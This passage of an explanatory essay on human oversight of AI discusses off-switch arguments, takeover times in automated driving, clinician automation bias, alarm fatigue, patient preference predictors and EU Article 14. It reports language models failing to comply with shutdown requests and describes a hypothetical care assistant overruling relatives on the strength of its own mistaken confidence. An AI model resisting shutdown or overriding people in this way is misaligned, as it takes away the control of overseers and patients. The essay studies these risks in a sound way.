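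Whether this kind of override is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely systems are to resist shutdown when it matters. Thorstad examines several arguments that such resistance could lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and finds that each needs further assumptions. A common argument is that staying on helps with almost any goal, but a system may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. One mathematical argument assumes that training gives no evidence about how a system will act in new situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

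Thorstad also relies on the off-switch game's reasoning that a shutdown request is evidence against carrying on. This reply can fail, as in Carey's example, where the sign error prevents any evidence about θ from changing the system's choice. But Carey chose the 10% error rate for illustration. If the sign error occurred less than about 6% of the time, the system would be worth using even without a switch, though a reliable switch would still make it safer.

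*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven language models and found that they failed to comply with genuine shutdown requests 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the kind of task. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 11.7%. The models usually complied more often when they could verify who had sent the request.

### Why a working switch isn't enough

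A reliable override also works when the person using it is mistaken. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 would each benefit a patient by 10 units and 50 would each harm a patient by 20. If doctors stop 40 of the bad ones, they prevent 800 units of harm. If they also stop 5% of the good ones, patients lose 475 units of benefit, so the override helps overall. If they stop 10% of the good ones, patients lose 950 and would be better off without the override. An override could also block the right treatment for the patient who thinks comfort care rules out pain relief.

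People can also misuse an override. Biyani and colleagues found that when models could not verify requests, those that complied most reliably with genuine ones tended to be the easiest for an unauthorised person to stop. A false stop order may only interrupt a service, but a channel that lets people change a system's goals is more dangerous. *Corrigibility Transformation* warns that someone could use such a channel to redirect a beneficial system towards private interests, so designers must decide who may use it and for which changes. Carey and Everitt add that some users will make harmful requests, and that designers may need to limit users' control or place it under a democratic process.

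People also have to decide when to use the switch. Nayebi proves that a system can be fully corrigible and still do more harm than good, because people may fail to stop it. His guarantee of a net benefit, like Carey and Everitt's, therefore assumes that people are vigilant. But a doctor who stops every recommendation also counts as vigilant, since the definition sets no limit on unnecessary stops. To get any benefit from the assistant, the doctor must be able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

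## Whether people can intervene in time

A doctor who can tell that a recommendation is wrong still has to stop it before the harm becomes permanent. Designs that make a system accept shutdown don't help if the order comes too late. Human override is a chain in which someone notices a problem, understands it, decides what to do and acts, and the action then takes effect. It prevents the harm only if

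time to notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time to irreversible harm

with both sides measured from the start of the error.

Suppose the care-planning assistant books an operation that the patient doesn't want. A nurse reads the booking after one day, takes two more to find out what the patient thinks comfort care involves, and waits a day for a doctor's decision. The surgical unit needs another day to cancel. If the operation is two weeks away, the hospital has nine days to spare, but if it is tomorrow morning, the same staff with the same cancel button may be too late, because the operation may be over before the nurse has read the booking.

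Drivers can have much less time to intervene. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two vehicles in situations that their automated steering couldn't handle. The alert telling the driver to take over came only about half a second before the vehicles left their lane. Drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to respond to such an alert, so anyone who waited for it would almost certainly have responded too late.

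Each step can also fail completely, no matter how much time there is. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed 59% of the time. A perfect stop button would improve only the last step and raise the total to 66%. Even the last step can be slow. OpenAI took about a day to complete its rollback of GPT-4o.

### Drivers taking back control

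Researchers have measured the speed of human intervention most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it covers found an average of 2.72 seconds over 520 cases, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others.

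A driver who has responded to a takeover request may not yet have control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divided 540 takeovers into two stages. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, about 7 seconds in total. Researchers commonly test the same interval between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. One driver took 21.2 seconds for the second stage alone. If the length of that stage follows a log-normal distribution, as response times often do, one driver in 20 would need more than about 9 seconds for it.

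The studies that Liang and colleagues compare mostly suggest time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the suggested budget was 6 seconds longer than the takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A longer budget isn't always better, because drivers tend to take longer when they have more time and may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long the individual driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. That would require reliable predictions, and a weakness of the research behind them is that takeover times in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars.

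A hospital could apply the same idea to requests for a doctor's approval. Suppose doctors usually answer within two hours, but one in ten takes a full day. Sending requests six hours before an operation will often work in a trial, but the answer will still come too late for about one patient in ten.

### Clinicians who accept wrong advice

More time doesn't help if the person sees nothing wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had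 planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the planted errors did no damage in the three cases without them, scores in the cases with them fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the training didn't prevent the errors from spreading even though reading the advice was optional.

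Experience helps people resist a model's wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system's help. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These figures shouldn't be taken as rates for ordinary practice, because users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents, more senior trainees were also much less prone to automation bias.

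Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists working with the model usually caught them, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of these hallucinations were mild, and some were easy to check, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report didn't mention. But a patient's file may contain nothing that contradicts a mistake about the patient's values. For example, a doctor reviewing the care-planning assistant's advice would see three choices of aggressive treatment and a recommendation that fits them.

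Warnings can reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training reviewed six cases, three with planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. But the signal can't reveal a mistake that all three models share, and an ensemble of reward models has the same limitation.

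### Too many alarms

People also become less responsive to warnings when they are exposed to too many. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is well known in intensive care. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about one every 90 seconds. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* estimates that responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time, though only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to a clinical response.

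Estimates of how many alarms are false seem to conflict. One study classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and 15.3% as false, while *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites research in which 85% to 99% were false or clinically insignificant. Much of the gap is probably because the second estimate includes alarms that are correct but need no action. For example, a low-oxygen alarm may need no action because the level often returns to normal within seconds, but it still interrupts the nurse.

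In the worst case, people turn off the alarms that are meant to alert them. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a study of government hospitals in Makkah, found that nurses in units with frequent false alarms often disabled the alarms. Rest alone may not solve alarm fatigue. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month didn't report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer, although such a small sample could miss a real difference. Better alarms are more promising. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which training that included setting alarms for individual patients reduced both fatigue and false alarms. It also cites evidence that nurses often leave the default settings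 in place.

Designers of an alarm for a faulty value model have to consider how staff will respond to it as well as how quickly it detects a fault. A lower threshold shortens the statistical detection delay, but if the extra false alarms make staff slower to investigate, the total time before someone intervenes can increase. Suppose the assistant flags 20 of its 50 daily recommendations for a doctor's attention, and only one of those 20 needs changing. The doctor then finds a problem in 5% of flagged cases, which is about how often the least useful intensive-care alarms lead to action.

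### When the patient cannot answer

Suppose the patient now has a stroke and can't communicate. The assistant is still almost certain that the patient puts length of life first. The patient can no longer answer the question about pain relief or refuse the next treatment.

Decisions then usually pass to a surrogate, often a close relative, who tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. Doctors call this substituted judgment. A 2006 systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies of how accurately surrogates do this. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that patients in these studies said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The review covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers.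 Surrogates were right about 68% of the time, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) says they rarely do better. Results vary between studies, with *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* listing agreement rates from 33% to 100% and a median of 71%.

The evidence is mixed on whether discussing preferences in advance makes surrogates more accurate. One of the dementia studies, with 50 pairs, found that surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were significantly more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* cites other research in which earlier conversations made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, without clearly making them more accurate. Such conversations could make surrogates more confident than they should be.

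An error rate of 32% is also far above the 18% limit for deferring in the off-switch example. The assistant would therefore overrule the relatives, even though its confidence comes from the choices that misled it. The relatives may not be an independent check either, because they saw the same choices. They are more useful if they remember what the patient said about pain.

### Predicting what the patient would have wanted

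In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative called a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it as a way to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose, using a survey of many people about treatments and the patient's characteristics, such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that a prediction based on other people's answers doesn't respect the patient as an individual.

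Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a personalised version, the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material written by or about the patient, and the model would help the surrogate by predicting what the patient would choose. The proposal drew more than a dozen published replies. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answered these replies in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, but acknowledged that they hadn't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

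Some of the objections are technical. Language models can give inconsistent answers, and irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness, can change the result. Earp and colleagues accept this but point out that framing affects people too, and argue that only experiments can settle whether models or people do better.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's messages and records contain evidence of what they wanted, people can read it directly and in context. If they contain none, the model's plausible answer will rest at best on what similar people want. This argument is less convincing when the evidence consists of hundreds of weak hints that no relative has time to read. But a tool that found those passages and showed them to the family would also meet that need, and the family could check its work.

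The tests so far support modest claims. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation. It tested three models, one using demographic data, one using information likely to be in medical records, and one using richer personal information. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did. The most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time, so it was wrong about roughly three people in ten. Such scores are also hard to judge without knowing how many people gave each answer. If 65% of a group wanted resuscitation, a rule that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

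*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn a person's moral views from 20 of their choices about who should receive a kidney. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted the person's other choices with 82.4% accuracy, or 76.1% when people could also answer that they were undecided. So the choices contained useful information that the language models did not use. Fine-tuning, which the P4 would rely on, might work better than putting examples in a prompt, but this result gives no reason to assume it would.

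Nobody can fully validate the predictions of a personalized patient preference predictor (P4). A patient who dies can't confirm them, and one who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on competent people's answers to hypothetical cases and, where possible, on people who are about to lose capacity. A predictor could score perfectly on these tests and still reproduce a patient's misunderstanding. If a patient misunderstood comfort care, a P4 trained on their messages would correctly predict that they would ask for aggressive treatment.

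Errors may also affect some groups of patients more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that medical records often document the preferences of marginalised patients poorly, and that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. A model can't determine from the records alone how much of that difference reflects what patients want and how much reflects mistrust of doctors.

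### What can replace the patient's veto

A hospital can ask patients to correct the model while they still have capacity. An advance statement records what someone wants in case they lose it. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write one, and that those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. Some of the P4's commentators suggest using it to draft the statement while the person can still read, correct and approve it. This is a better use of the technology than predicting for someone who is unconscious, because the person can check the prediction, which makes it trustworthy.

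Advance statements can also go out of date. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A statement has to reach the people who act on it, but in a study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, patients' expressed wishes agreed with the orders in their medical record only 30.2% of the time. For the care-planning assistant, the statement should include what the patient understood about each treatment, so that a later reader can spot a false belief.

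The hospital would still need to check that the assistant uses the statement, and could use the method in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026). The method adds one sentence to a medical case, such as a patient's remark that quality of life matters more than length of life, and has a language model rate its recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). The same case with no stated preference is the baseline. If reversing the stated values doesn't change the rating, the statement has had no effect on how aggressive the advice is.

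A second reviewer can help if their mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. If each misses 30% of wrong recommendations, two independent reviewers would both miss only 9%. But two doctors who rely on the same incorrect note about the patient's wishes could both miss the same 30%. The second reviewer should therefore look at the original evidence, or speak to a different relative, before seeing the assistant's advice.

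Starting with a treatment that doctors can stop leaves more time before harm becomes irreversible. Suppose the relatives say that the patient would refuse a ventilator, and there is a 32% chance that they are wrong. Suppose also that wrongly withholding it loses 100 units of value, while three unwanted days on it lose 10. Withholding it immediately has an expected loss of 32. Ventilating for three days has an expected loss of 6.8, if that is long enough to find out what the patient wanted. Withholding becomes the better choice once three unwanted days lose more than about 47 units, which could be true for someone who dreaded being kept on a ventilator. A trial of treatment also needs a fixed review date, or it may continue because nobody decides to stop it.

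### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

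- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These duties cover every step of the chain, but Article 14 sets no time limit for any of them, even though a stop button that nobody could reach before an operation began would defeat the article's aim of preventing or minimising risk. The requirement on automation bias also looks weak given the trial in Pakistan, where participants had practised critically evaluating AI output and still did worse when the advice was wrong. Article 14 does require two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this rule covers only remote biometric identification, not medical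 decisions, and it exempts some uses in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The later date would probably apply to the care-planning assistant if it counts as a medical device. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

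### Four ways to arrange oversight

| Arrangement | Delay | Workload | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Every action waits for a person | High, and rises with every case | Mistakes a reviewer can see in a single case | Mistakes the reviewer shares or accepts through automation bias |
| Monitoring with a stop button | None before the action, but harm continues until someone stops it | Lower per case, but needs constant attention | Repeated or visible faults | A single irreversible mistake, and harm nobody reports |
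| Staged rollout | Most users wait for the new version | Moderate, for a limited time | Faults that appear only in real use, including late ones | Rare faults, and faults the old version also has |
| Automatic safe fallback | Almost none once triggered | Low after the design work | Missing responses and limits the designers foresaw | Confident mistakes that trigger no rule |

If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking all 50 of the assistant's daily recommendations would take more than eight hours. A doctor with two hours could check 12 properly, or spend about two and a half minutes on each of the 50 and probably accept most of them. If only five of the 50 lead to something irreversible, checking those would take 50 minutes. The hospital should choose them by the type of procedure, not by the value model's estimate of the stakes.

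Monitoring is adequate for the rest as long as staff can reverse a mistake after finding it. Staged rollout makes monitoring safer but can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one recommendation in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 50, or ten days' worth if the hospital starts with five a day.

A fallback determines what a system does when people don't respond in time. If every operation the assistant books is cancelled unless a doctor confirms it by the previous evening, a missed message leads to a postponement instead of an unwanted operation. Cars that slow down when a driver doesn't respond use the same principle. Designers still have to decide which fallback is safe, and doing nothing isn't always safe. For a patient who has stopped breathing and left no instructions, the fallback should be to start treatment, since waiting could be fatal and doctors can withdraw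 a ventilator later.
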